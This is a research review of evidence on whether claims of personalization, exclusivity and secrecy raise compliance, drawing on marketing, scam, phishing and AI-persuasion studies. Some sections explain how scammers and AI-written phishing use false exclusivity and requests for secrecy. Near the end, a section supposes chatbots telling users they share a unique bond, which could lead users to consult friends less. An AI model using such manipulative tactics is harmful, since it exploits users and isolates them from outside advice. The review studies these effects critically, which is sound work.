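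Only 12.9% of people chose the offer for classic readers, while more than 32% chose the one aimed at the average person. Simonson attributes this to buyers expecting a seller who knows their tastes to have raised the price. If an offer seems meant for people who care less about the product, a keen buyer can feel that they have found a bargain and outsmarted the seller.

That explanation is plausible, but the two descriptions differed in other ways. Someone who likes financial news may not think of themselves as a "classic reader" of *The Economist*, and an offer meant to excite ordinary people may sound more generous. Neither description claimed that the seller had tailored the offer to an individual. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people think about a seller's motives than that the words "for you" cut sales by more than half.

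Other research suggests that people prefer a good fit when it looks accidental. Research described in the American Marketing Association's *JM Insights in the Classroom* found that pleasant chance encounters with products make customers more satisfied, but not when marketers planned the encounter to target them. *Don't take IT Personally* (2016), a large field experiment with ads for a mobile app, found that making the targeting explicit made the ads less effective. The researchers thought privacy concerns were probably responsible.

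Still, telling people that a message is tailored doesn't always make it less persuasive. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people real political ads from Facebook that either matched their personality or didn't. Half of the matching ads came with a popup warning. In the later versions, the popup said the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". In three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, people rated matching ads as more persuasive, and the warning had no meaningful effect.

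The studies were large enough to detect even a 5% reduction in the ratings. However, the popup appeared only on matching ads, so the studies cannot show whether a claim of tailoring would make an ordinary ad more or less persuasive. Participants also rated the ads in a survey, whereas people who saw the mobile app's ads were deciding what to do with a real product, which may have given them more reason to think about their privacy.

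An explicit warning about motive can have a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot shifted opinions by 13.1 points when a prominent notice told people they were talking to an AI, almost the same as with no disclosure. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed the chatbot's instructions and its intent to persuade them. The notice did not mention tailoring, but the result suggests that people care more about a persuader's aim than about the technology behind it.

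### When a claim of tailoring is likely to help

Telling readers that a message was tailored to them can lead them to expect a better fit, but it can also make them ask what the sender stands to gain. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on the product. Simonson suggests that personalized offers may still work for books, music and clothes, where personal taste matters a lot. For cars, large appliances and insurance, buyers care more about good value, so a seller may do better without claiming that the offer is personalized.

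The horoscope and pain machine studies also tested claims of personalization in unusually favourable settings. Nobody was trying to sell the participants anything, and they had reason to believe the claim because they had just given the supposed expert information about themselves. An ad that reveals that the advertiser has been tracking someone's behaviour also gives that person a reason to believe it was made for them, but a less welcome one.

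The adult education centre could therefore tell Ines that it picked the Saturday class because she wrote on its form that she works weekday evenings. She can see where the information came from and how it helps her. If the centre instead offered her "a special price, just for you", she might wonder whether her colleagues were paying less. A single published price for everybody would remove that worry. These are inferences from quite different experiments, though, and nobody has tested them together.

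### Separating the claim from the content in AI messages

Most AI experiments cannot show what a claim of tailoring adds. Argyle and colleagues tested tailored content without the claim, while Yazan and colleagues studied a chatbot that combined the two. In the stock-picking experiment *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who noticed that a chatbot was tailoring its advice to their situation still changed their decisions more often than people who got untailored advice. Noticing the tailoring evidently didn't cancel its effect, but it may not have added to it either.

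*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the belief that a message is tailored from the tailoring itself. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and each held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Halfway through the session, an experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read these signals. In one of the two remaining conversations it did not receive them, so participants had been told about adaptation that was not happening.

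Before anyone mentioned the signals, participants rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the non-adaptive version. Afterwards, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.78), and ratings were lower overall. If believing that the chatbot was adapting made it more persuasive, ratings should have risen, especially for the non-adaptive version.

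Adaptation had a different effect on opinions, shifting them an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale across all four conversations (0.06 to 1.07). Wei and colleagues found no sign that opinions moved more or less after the announcement. As with the warnings on political ads, knowing about the adaptation did not seem to protect people from it.

But the announcement always came halfway through, because people cannot forget what they have been told. Participants may have given lower ratings later simply because they were tired of arguing with a chatbot. Hearing that the chatbot is monitoring your heart rate is also much more unsettling than reading "chosen for you".

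Even the benefit of adaptation is uncertain. The adaptive chatbot had extra instructions as well as extra data. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version. Making more statements and asking fewer questions might have made it more persuasive with anyone. Giving it another person's heart rate and pupil measurements would have been a good test of whether adapting to the individual mattered.

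No AI experiment seems to have randomly added a claim of tailoring to both generic and tailored messages and then measured whether people did what the messages asked. Matz and colleagues told people about the tailoring but did not measure actual purchases.

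## Do exclusive offers and exclusive information win more compliance?

Exclusive offers probably lead some existing customers to buy more, but other people prefer offers open to everyone. There is less evidence on exclusive information. The most famous result, that beef buyers placed about six times their usual orders after hearing private news of a shortage, comes from an unpublished dissertation. Researchers have studied scarcity much more, but their results don't reliably predict the effects of exclusivity.

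Brock's commodity theory treats exclusive offers and exclusive information alike. It predicts that people will value a thing more if there is any limit on access to it, such as a small stock, a deadline or a guest list. Brock used "value" to mean a thing's power to affect attitudes and behaviour, which for a message includes its power to persuade.

### How much scarcity helps

In a 1991 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Michael Lynn found a small average correlation (0.12) between scarcity and how much people valued a product. The effect varied between experiments by more than chance could explain, but Lynn had too few results to work out why.

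Two newer meta-analyses include many more results. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies, and *A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) combined 335 results from 37 articles. Both report a standardized difference, which is the gap between the average answers of people who saw a scarce product and those who saw an ordinary one, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary).

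Barton and colleagues estimate that scarcity raises purchase intentions by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.25 to 0.37), which would be about half a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 59% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen the scarce product would be keener to buy it than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group.

| Kind of scarcity | Barton and colleagues | Ladeira and colleagues |
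|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| High demand | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Restricted supply | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Limited time | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Limited quantity | No single figure | 0.29 |

In both meta-analyses, limiting time and limiting quantity worked about equally well. Barton and colleagues separate quantity limits due to high demand from those due to restricted supply, and neither type differed significantly from time limits in its effect.

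Findings differ on whether it matters why a product is scarce. Ladeira and colleagues found that scarcity caused by high demand had a much larger effect than scarcity caused by restricted supply, while Barton and colleagues found no significant difference. The distinction is relevant to exclusivity because a limited edition suggests that few people will own the product, while a nearly empty shelf suggests that many already do. If people mainly wanted to own something exclusive, restricted supply should work better.

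The studies are hard to sort into these categories. Ladeira and colleagues give "while stocks last" as an example of high demand, but a shopper might take it to mean that the shop ordered very little. They also combined purchase intentions with other outcomes, such as how desirable a product seemed.

Some of their averages are also hard to reconcile. They sorted 291 of their 335 results by whether the shortage affected a particular brand or variety, or a whole product category. The average effect was 0.39 for the 31 results about brands or varieties and 0.16 for the 260 about categories. If every result counted equally, the other 44 would have to average about 0.9 for the overall effect to be 0.28. Barton and colleagues' estimates are probably more reliable.

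Their results suggest that the best kind of scarcity depends on the product:

| Product | High demand | Restricted supply | Limited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Material goods | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Bought for pleasure | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Bought for practical use | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Used where others can see | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Used in private | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

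For experiences, pleasures and things that other people can see, restricted supply worked better than high demand. Barton and colleagues attribute this to a wish to be different from others. For practical products, only high demand helped, perhaps because it suggests that the product does its job. A pottery course is an experience that people mostly take for pleasure, so telling Ines that places are limited should work better than telling her that the course is popular. However, some of these averages are based on few results, with only six for limited-time offers of practical products.

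Almost all of this research measures what people say they would do, and only 24 of the 416 results measured actual behaviour. An earlier meta-analysis, Oruc's *The Effects of Product Scarcity on Consumer Behavior* (2015), found that scarcity increased actual purchases as well as intentions. It covered 17 outcomes and lists ten that scarcity significantly raised. Perceived value and perceived quality are not on that list, although commodity theory predicts that scarcity raises both, and Barton and colleagues found that it did.

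### Why scarcity does not settle the question

Scarcity can make people want something for reasons other than exclusivity. In Barton and colleagues' data, scarcity raised perceived popularity by 0.71 standard deviations and perceived exclusivity by 0.52. Popularity is nearly the opposite of exclusivity, so a shopper who hurries to buy the last jar on the shelf may want it because it seems popular rather than exclusive. Researchers have seldom measured perceived exclusivity, and the estimate for it comes from only six results and 492 people.

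Deadlines work differently again, because an offer that ends on Friday excludes nobody who acts in time. People may respond because they expect to regret missing it. Every time limit in Barton and colleagues' data came with a sales promotion, so it is unclear how well a deadline works without one.

A purchase restriction can raise sales even when it applies to every customer and so gives no one an exclusive deal. In *Framing the Deal*, Inman, Peter and Raghubir (1997) used supermarket scanner data to study limits on how many of a product each customer could buy, and argue that shoppers take such a limit as a sign of a good deal. In one follow-up experiment, restrictions helped only with people who do not much enjoy thinking, which fits the idea that scarcity works as a simple cue.

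To separate the two, the adult education centre could offer one course only to hospital staff, with room for all of them, and another to the whole town, then compare the responses. Few experiments have made a comparison like this.

### Who prefers an exclusive offer?

The best-known research on exclusive offers, *Does exclusivity always pay off?* (Barone and Roy, 2010), compared discounts for selected customers with more widely available ones. Across three studies, men tended to rate the exclusive discount higher, while women tended to prefer the more inclusive one.

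Barone and Roy attribute this to how people see themselves. People who see themselves mainly as independent can take an exclusive deal as a sign that they are special, while people who see themselves mainly in relation to others may feel better about a deal that everyone can share. In Western countries, men more often have the first kind of self-image and women the second, but this is only an average difference, so a marketer who chose between exclusive and open offers by gender would be using a crude substitute for self-image.

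A prior relationship with the firm also mattered. People who had built up little goodwill with the firm through past purchases rated exclusive and open deals equally highly. A regular customer can see an exclusive discount as a reward for loyalty, but a new customer has not earned one and may see it as an ordinary discount. "A thank-you price for past students" would make sense to Ines because she has dealt with the centre before.

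Scarcity does not seem to follow the same pattern. Barton and colleagues found that its effect was about twice as large for unfamiliar brands (0.41) as for familiar ones (0.21), with no sign that it depended on the share of women in a study. These comparisons are between studies, which makes them weaker than comparisons within an experiment, and people can know a brand without being its customers. Still, they are another reason not to assume that scarcity and exclusivity work the same way.

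A preference for one kind of deal doesn't necessarily lead to more sales. Broeder and Nguyen (2020), in *Deal exclusivity in cross-cultural e-commerce*, showed 208 people in the Netherlands and Vietnam an online ad for holiday accommodation. Half saw "offer for members only!" and the rest saw "offer for everyone!" The first group rated the offer as more exclusive, at an average of 3.73 out of 5 compared with 1.86 for the second, but the wording had no significant effect on whether people said they would book.

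The researchers report an indirect effect instead. People found the members' offer more useful, and those who found an offer useful were more willing to book. The 95% interval they print for this effect, −0.24 to 0.02, includes zero, but that could be a misprint, because both relationships were significant on their own. Even if it is, finding an offer useful and wanting to book could both come from liking the accommodation.

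The bigger problem is that the scenario only asked people to imagine looking for somewhere to stay. Anyone who did not think of themselves as a member could have read "members only" to mean they could not book. The experiment may therefore have combined the reactions of people who were pleased to be included with those of people who were annoyed at being left out.

Exclusivity can make an offer seem more personal. In the study, people rated the members' offer as slightly more targeted at them (2.45 compared with 2.14 out of 5), although the ad contained nothing about them. If an exclusive offer increases sales, this may be part of the reason.

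The Dutch and Vietnamese participants responded similarly to exclusivity. Barone and Roy's explanation implies that the Dutch would have a stronger preference for exclusive deals, since the Netherlands is the more individualistic country. Broeder and Nguyen also cite an earlier study in which Dutch consumers preferred open offers and Mexican consumers preferred exclusive ones, the opposite of what that explanation implies. Nationality is evidently not a reliable basis for choosing between the two kinds of offer.

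The word "exclusive" doesn't guarantee a response. *Do Products Labeled Retailer "Exclusive" Affect Consumer Behavior?* (Upshaw and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on products that one retail chain sells and advertises as its own exclusives, often with only a trivial difference from the ordinary version. The results suggested that the label was ineffective, contrary to what managers expect. But anybody can walk into the shop and buy such a product, so the label gives a customer little reason to feel chosen.

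### The people left out

An exclusive offer also affects people who do not get it. In *Benefitting a few at the expense of many?*, Newman, Cinelli and colleagues (2019) found that these people responded unfavourably to the firm because they felt socially excluded. The researchers tested whether loyalty to the firm changed this response, in order to rule out a simple sense of unfairness as the explanation. They also found the effect outside the laboratory and measured actual purchases in response to a real exclusive offer.

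A firm that counts only the responses of the people it selected will therefore overestimate what the offer achieved. Suppose the centre sends a special price to 100 of its 1,000 past students, and their booking rate rises from 5% to 10%, which adds 5 bookings. If the other 900 hear about it and their booking rate falls from 5% to 4%, the centre loses 9 bookings, for a net loss of 4. The loss depends on the others finding out, which is much more likely with a poster in the lobby than with a private email.

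### Exclusivity and personalization together

Lee and Kim come closest to measuring the effects of personalization and exclusivity side by side. They used a firm's purchase records to estimate the separate effects of tailoring an offer and of notifying fewer customers. Their model estimates whether a customer buys, then how much they spend. Customers responded positively to both features.

Tailoring had less effect on extremely loyal customers than on other loyal customers, while the effect of notifying fewer people was the same for both groups. Extremely loyal customers may already buy most of what they want from the firm, so a well-chosen coupon would add little. Being one of the few to hear about an offer could still please them. If so, a firm would gain more by tailoring offers for its moderately loyal customers than for its most loyal ones.

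This interaction is between tailoring and loyalty, so it does not show whether a tailored offer becomes more effective when fewer people get it. The estimates also come from purchase records, and the firm may have sent its most selective promotions to customers who were already more likely to buy. A model can adjust only for customer differences that appear in the records.

The number of people notified is also different from perceived exclusivity, because customers can't see how many others received the same message unless the firm tells them or they ask around. If customers did not know, any effect of notifying fewer of them must have had another cause, such as small promotions suiting their recipients better.

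*Promotional Tactics for Online Viral Marketing Campaigns* (Koch and Benlian, 2015) reports an experiment that avoids selection bias by assigning messages at random, but it tested scarcity rather than exclusivity. The researchers promoted StyleCrowd, an online fashion service that they had invented for the experiment, according to *Business Model Development in IT Startups* (Koch, 2015). They varied whether the promotion was personalized and whether it was scarce, and recorded whether people referred it to others. This was real compliance, although passing on a promotion is a much smaller commitment than buying something.

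Scarcity affected referrals whether or not the promotion was personalized. Personalization helped only when the promotion was not scarce. Invented figures for the pottery course show what such a pattern could look like, with each cell giving the share of people who forward the email to a friend:

| | No limit on places | Only ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 4% | 8% |
| Personalized email | 6% | 8% |

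If the centre compared only the first and last of these emails, it would find that using both tactics doubled the forwarding rate. It might then pay for personalization in every future email, although the ten places alone would have worked just as well. A test of both tactics needs all four versions to show how much each one contributes.

Koch and Benlian found evidence that scarcity worked by making the offer seem more valuable, while personalization worked by making people feel grateful to the marketer. The two effects did not add together when the tactics were combined. Perhaps people who already see an offer as valuable need no further reason to share it, or perhaps a scarce offer looks like a sales tactic and leaves them less grateful for the personalization.

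It is unclear whether exclusivity would also cancel the benefit of personalization. Scarcity turns other recipients into competitors, while an invitation to a small group may feel like a favour, much as a personalized message does. Exclusivity and personalization could therefore overlap even more than scarcity and personalization did. Or they could strengthen each other, since a detail about Ines would make it more believable that the centre had chosen her. But a special price might make her suspicious of the seller's motives, as claims of tailoring might.

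### The beef buyers

The famous result on exclusive information comes from a study in Amram Knishinsky's 1982 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Scarcity of Material and Exclusivity of Information on Industrial Buyer Perceived Risk in Provoking a Purchase Decision*. Knishinsky was studying at Arizona State University and owned a beef-importing company. Salespeople phoned the company's customers, who bought beef for supermarkets and other food retailers, and used one of three pitches.

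| Sales pitch | Size of orders |
|---|---|
| Usual pitch | Baseline |
| Usual pitch, plus news that imported beef would soon be scarce | About double |
| The same news, plus the information that it came from exclusive contacts and was not generally available | About six times the baseline |

Both the news and the claim that it came from private sources were true. Since the buyers in the last two groups heard the same news of a shortage, exclusivity seems to have roughly tripled orders. The buyers were professionals spending real money, a strength that most research on scarcity lacks.

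Most people know the study through *Influence*, a bestselling book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The book is not an independent check on the study, because Cialdini taught at Arizona State and had discussed scarcity and exclusive information with Knishinsky beforehand. No journal reviewed the study, and nobody seems to have published a replication in the decades since.

Cialdini's account gives the multiples but not the number of buyers behind them, and one very large order can sharply raise an average. Suppose ten supermarkets usually order one tonne of beef each. If the news leads one large chain to order 51 tonnes while the other nine order their usual tonne, the average order is six times the baseline. The salespeople also knew which pitch they were giving and may have pushed harder when the story was more exciting.

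The buyers also had a good business reason to respond. Beef prices rise once everyone knows about a shortage, so a buyer who hears early can stock up at the old price. This makes private news of a shortage worth more money than public news, regardless of how buyers feel about being insiders. The buyers may also have ordered less in the following months, in which case the pitch affected the timing of their purchases more than the total amount.

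The only exclusive news any group heard was about a shortage, so it is impossible to tell whether exclusivity would have increased orders without the threat of scarcity. If the centre told Ines in confidence that a famous potter would teach the March course, she could not resell the news or use it to get a better price. Any effect on her would have to come from curiosity, feeling trusted or wanting to attend, and Knishinsky's study has little bearing on those.

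The study is reasonable evidence that exclusive news can increase orders when acting early is profitable, but the sixfold figure is too poorly documented to use as an estimate of how much exclusivity adds, even for beef.

### Secrecy as a sign of quality

People may also take exclusive information more seriously because they assume it is better. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) call this the secrecy heuristic and tested it in three experiments on foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations. In the second, people rated the information in genuine US government documents as higher quality when the researchers described it as secret. In the third, people thought better of others' decisions when these were supposedly based on secret information.

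Describing the same document in two ways is a strong design because the text itself cannot have caused the difference in ratings. Snyder and Larson used the same design with their personality description. Unlike the beef buyers, the participants had nothing to gain financially from acting first.

However, foreign policy is a favourable setting for the effect. Governments classify documents partly because the contents are sensitive and hard to obtain, so people can reasonably expect a secret report to contain something that newspapers lack. A shop advertising a "secret sale" has no comparable reason for secrecy, and its customers know that it wants as many people as possible to come.

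Secrecy also differs from exclusivity because secret information need not make its reader feel special. Thousands of officials may have access to a secret document, and a reader can believe it is reliable without feeling chosen to see it. The participants judged documents and decisions, so the experiments are evidence about perceived quality, which is closer to trust than to compliance. The experiments did not test whether someone who receives a secret tip is more likely to do what the sender asks.

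## What is known about exclusivity in scams and in AI-written messages?

Fraudsters often tell people that nobody else is getting an offer, but no study seems to have measured how much this claim adds to a scam's success. Despite its faults, Knishinsky's beef experiment included a group that heard the same news without being told it was exclusive, and fraud research has no equivalent. Fraud researchers mostly use "scarcity" to mean deadlines or limited places, and trials of AI-written messages mix exclusivity with other tactics.

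Claims of exclusivity are common in scams. *OFT exposes tricks of the fraud trade* reports a warning from the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer regulator, that scammers tell targets "they alone have been chosen because they are special" while sending the same scam to thousands of others. Because their claim doesn't have to be true, scammers don't give up other sales the way an honest firm does when it limits a discount to ten customers.

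### What scam victims reported

The most detailed study of victims' decisions is *The psychology of scams* (2009), which psychologists at the University of Exeter carried out for the Office of Fair Trading. It covered mass-marketed scams such as bogus lotteries and miracle cures.

| Part | Material | Evidence on exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 25 people who had lost money | Victims' own explanations |
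| Text analysis | 583 scam messages | How scammers describe their offers |
| Questionnaires | 219 people, including victims and non-victims | Ratings of how scarce and unique an offer seemed |
| Mail experiment | 10,000 mock prize letters | None, because exclusivity did not vary |

The psychologists' term "scarcity cues" covers several tactics. Scammers address the person individually, suggest that the offer is unique to them and demand a quick reply. In the interviews, some victims said they had felt they were being offered something rare, but most of their examples were about time. One recalled being told that a deadline had passed but that the sellers would kindly allow a little longer because they had not sold their whole allocation. That pitch combined a deadline, a limited supply and a personal favour. The victim blamed the deadline, saying they would have made more enquiries with more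 time.

In the questionnaires, victims and near-victims agreed more than non-victims with the possible reasons for responding to a scam. But the groups differed no more on the scarcity and uniqueness of the offer than on trust, liking or the other reasons. Victims may be more open to every kind of persuasion, or they may have looked for explanations afterwards.

The mail experiment varied the size of the prize, how official the letter looked and whether it appealed to strong emotions. For ethical and legal reasons, the psychologists could not ask for money, so they counted returned questionnaires and asked people how likely they were to respond to such an offer. The number of returns did not differ significantly between the eight versions of the letter.

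The experiment gives a reason to be careful with the interviews and questionnaires. Half the envelopes presented the letter as research from the start. The other half showed the mock prize first and revealed the explanation only to people who opened them. In the first group, larger prizes made people say they were more likely to respond, mainly those who had responded to a scam before. In the second group, prize size made no overall difference. People's considered opinions about what would tempt them may therefore be a poor guide to what does, and the study's evidence on exclusivity is mostly such opinions.

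Fischer, Lea and Evans (2013), in *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?*, again used questionnaires and found that a large promised reward and trust in the message mattered most. The three had also worked on the Office of Fair Trading study, so their paper does not independently confirm it. They did not test exclusivity experimentally either.

### Experiments with prize letters

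In *Call to claim your prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues (2018) varied the persuasion techniques in a scam letter. In their first experiment, 211 adults read that they had won a prize and rated their intention to contact an "activation number" to claim it. About 49% showed some willingness. Participants knew they were in an experiment, so this does not mean that half of all recipients would respond at home.

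The paper calls the techniques scarcity and authority. According to *Why are there so many suckers?*, an account of the research for general readers in The Conversation, the authority version claimed that the sender had obtained the recipient's name from Target, a large American retailer. The scarcity version told people to act by 30 June, so "scarcity" in this experiment meant a deadline. Every version told recipients that they had already won, so the results cannot show what effect being singled out had.

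Wood and colleagues conclude that people's responses depended on the risks and benefits they perceived, regardless of the persuasion techniques in the letter. *Why comply?*, by Wood, Hengerer and colleagues, compared two styles of letter and again found that people who saw more risk were less willing to respond. Exclusivity could still matter, because someone who believes that a company picked them might expect a larger benefit or see less risk. Testing this would require an experiment that varies that belief.

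### Two uses of secrecy

Secrecy can help a fraudster by making an offer look more valuable and by stopping the target from asking anyone else about it.

The racing-tip scams that the Office of Fair Trading describes rely on the first. A self-styled racing expert claims to have inside information from trainers and owners, and charges hundreds of pounds for it. As with the beef buyers' news, people have a practical reason to want information that others lack, since a horse that everyone expects to win pays very little. One victim lost about £6,000, half in payments to the tipster and half on losing bets. The mailings also promise enormous winnings, look professional and mention limited places, so the losses don't show that the claim of inside information is what persuaded people.

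A request for confidentiality can increase a scam's takings even if nobody finds the offer more attractive, because fewer people seek advice before paying. Suppose that 100 people are ready to send a fraudster money. If 50 of them first ask a friend, and the friends talk 40 out of it, 60 will pay. If a request for confidentiality halves the number who ask, and friends dissuade the same share, 80 will pay, a third more.

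In a survey by the FINRA Foundation, a US financial education organization, people targeted by "opportunity-based" scams were more likely to lose money if they chose not to discuss the offer with anyone. Their silence may not have caused the losses, because people who are already convinced have less reason to ask for advice.

Victims may also keep quiet without being asked. Several victims in the Office of Fair Trading interviews hid their decision from other people. One avoided telling a husband who would probably have called it foolish, explaining, "I didn't want him sticking his oar in". The psychologists suggest that such victims half knew they were making a mistake and did not want anyone to confirm it. If so, a fraudster's request for secrecy may mostly give people an excuse to keep quiet when they already wanted to.

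A request for secrecy could also make people suspect fraud, since honest firms rarely mind if customers talk to their families about an offer. It is not known which effect is stronger, because none of these studies tested offers with and without a request for secrecy.

### Scarcity and authority in phishing

Phishing researchers have compared scarcity with other influence techniques, mostly using the six principles in Cialdini's *Influence*: scarcity, authority, liking, social proof (doing what others do), reciprocation (returning favours) and consistency (sticking to earlier commitments). Their results conflict on which technique works best.

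In the largest experiment covered here, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014, *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*) sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people. Recipients were more vulnerable to techniques that gave them a strong sense of choosing for themselves, and less vulnerable to ones that relied on a made-up shared past. The second finding suggests a limit on false claims of a special relationship, since a recipient who has never dealt with the sender can tell that the history is invented.

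Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, sent daily spear-phishing emails to 100 adults aged 18 to 37 and 58 aged 62 to 89. A browser plugin recorded their clicks over 21 days. More than 40% of participants clicked at least one link.

In *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015), 121 Australian students rated how safe it was to click on the links in 12 emails, some genuine and some fraudulent, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Creative Persuasion*, participants wrote phishing emails, and the researchers examined which strategies got other people to respond. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, reviewed 48 papers, one of which gives comparable rates for scarcity and liking. That paper is probably the one by Wright and colleagues, since authority did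 worst in both.

| Experiment | Scarcity | Authority | Other techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butavicius and colleagues | Links rated 0.32 points less safe than with authority | Links rated safest | Social proof did about as badly as scarcity |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Worked best on younger adults | Worked on both age groups | Reciprocation worked best on older adults |
| Field experiment in Sommestad and Karlzén | About 9% fell for it | Less effective than other techniques | About 10% fell for liking |
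| *Creative Persuasion* | Deadlines did not predict success | Among the most successful | Posing as a friend did well; offering deals did badly |

Part of the conflict probably comes from the emails themselves. Butavicius and colleagues used only one email for each combination of technique and email type, so the result for scarcity in ordinary phishing depends on a single message, and a different topic could have changed it. Sommestad and Karlzén cite a study in which 0.3% of people fell for a credit card scam and 37% fell for one about course registration. That gap is much larger than the difference between scarcity and liking.

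The comparisons between age groups are also fragile because only 12% of Oliveira and colleagues' participants clicked on more than one link, which left few clicks to divide among several techniques and two age groups.

The students rated links in scarcity emails about 0.12 points less safe than links in emails that used none of the three techniques, a difference that could be due to chance. In ordinary phishing emails, links seemed safest to them when the text used no technique. Pressure may have made readers suspicious, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. Imitating a real message seems to have mattered far more. The students judged links safe 71% of the time in fraudulent emails that copied genuine university ones, compared with 37% in ordinary phishing emails and 77% in the genuine emails.

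None of these results measures exclusivity. Butavicius and colleagues treated scarcity as a limited time to respond or a limited number of places on a course. Van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) analysed more than 80,000 emails that customers had reported to a large European financial organization. Their example of scarcity in *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* is a warning that an account will be restricted unless the owner updates it within 48 hours. Such a warning threatens to take away something every customer has, which is almost the opposite of offering something few people can get.

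Even scarcity and authority are hard to separate. Oliveira and colleagues' example of an authority email claims to come from a county corrections office, but it also gives the reader two days to respond. If that email worked, the deadline could be part of the reason.

The poor results for deals in *Creative Persuasion* are weak evidence about exclusivity, even though exclusive offers are usually deals. The paper's example of a deal is a fake lottery jackpot, and many people would delete such a message whether or not it was presented as exclusive to them.

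### Exclusivity in AI-written messages

No published experiment seems to have compared how many people complied with AI-written messages that were identical except for a claim of exclusivity. The AI phishing trials included many invitations, deadlines and limited places, but the messages containing them always differed from the others in other ways too.

In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, the human experts' email combined an offer of research work with a deadline and a limited number of places. A student might have clicked because the work suited them, because places were running out or because they were flattered to be approached, but the click rates do not show which of these reasons mattered.

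The Braunschweig trial has a less obvious version of the same problem. Some of the tailored emails were about a collaboration, which implies that the sender picked the recipient for a reason, whereas one of the generic emails was a password notice, which goes to everyone. Some of the extra clicks on the tailored emails could therefore have come from recipients feeling chosen, even if the details about their research added nothing. Sending everyone the same vague invitation to collaborate would have helped test this, because it implies selection without using personal details.

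The survey by Francia and colleagues comes closest to testing insider knowledge. Participants were most willing to open the link when the email named a coworker and a shared project, details that make the sender look like an insider. But the emails did not vary in whether they offered the recipient information that other people lacked, so the result is more about the sender's credibility than about exclusivity.

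AI may make false exclusivity more convincing. A scammer who posts the same letter to thousands of people risks two neighbours comparing their copies, or a suspicious reader finding the text in an online warning, but an AI system can word every message differently for a few cents. It can also include a fact about the person that seems to explain why the sender chose them. In 2009, the Office of Fair Trading found that crude word counts could recognize scam messages fairly accurately, which would be harder if every message were different. However, better wording doesn't remove an exclusive offer's other weaknesses, such as the question of why a stranger would be so generous. The phishing trials did not test these predictions.

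### Chatbots and special bonds

A chatbot can make a different kind of exclusivity claim by telling a user that their relationship is unique or that it has chosen them for something. This resembles the scam letter in that the same system may be talking to millions of people. The claim could also have both effects of secrecy. Users might value the chatbot's advice more if they think nobody else receives it, and they might consult friends less if they think nobody else would understand.

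It is still unclear whether such claims change what users do. No experiment appears to have had a chatbot tell some users, but not others, that they shared a unique bond with it, and then measured whether they followed its advice. Counting these statements in chat logs would show how common they are but not what effect they have, because people who spend the most time with a chatbot, or who ask it for affection, are likely to hear more of them and may already be more inclined to do what it suggests.

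The effect of claiming exclusivity would also be hard to separate from the effect of the user's relationship with the chatbot. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation can refer to things the user has told nobody else, which gives the user some reason to feel that the exchange is unlike any other, even if the chatbot never calls it special. Warmth and flattery could also increase compliance, and a chatbot can offer both without claiming exclusivity.

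## Is trust the reason tailored messages work?

Trust is probably not the reason tailored messages work, at least for AI-written advice. Two experiments from 2026 measured both trust and decisions. Tailoring made no detectable difference to trust in either, although in one it changed many people's decisions.

Trust could plausibly explain why tailored messages work. If the adult education centre's email mentions Ines's weekday shifts, she might conclude that the centre pays attention to its students, and book a place because she trusts it more. This explanation holds only if tailoring increases people's trust in the sender and that extra trust makes them more likely to comply. If either step fails, the email could still work in another way, such as by showing Ines that the Saturday class suits her, without improving her opinion of the centre.

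Many recipients of AI-tailored phishing emails named personalization as a reason for trusting them, which supports the idea that tailored messages work through trust. But people often don't know why they did something, so experiments are a better test.

### An assistant that argued with the experts

Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had listed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant questions, mostly from a prepared list, and it argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants again said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the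 experts.

The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. For half the participants, it said it would explain these arguments "based on your background" in a particular job, subject or hobby, and then used analogies and terms from that field. The researchers also gave it either a warm tone, with emojis and praise for people's questions, or a neutral tone with neither.

| Version | Fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget | "Competent" trust (1–7) | "Emotional" trust (1–7) |
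|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% | 5.09 | 4.60 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% | 4.80 | 4.44 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% | 4.87 | 4.56 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% | 4.79 | 4.47 |

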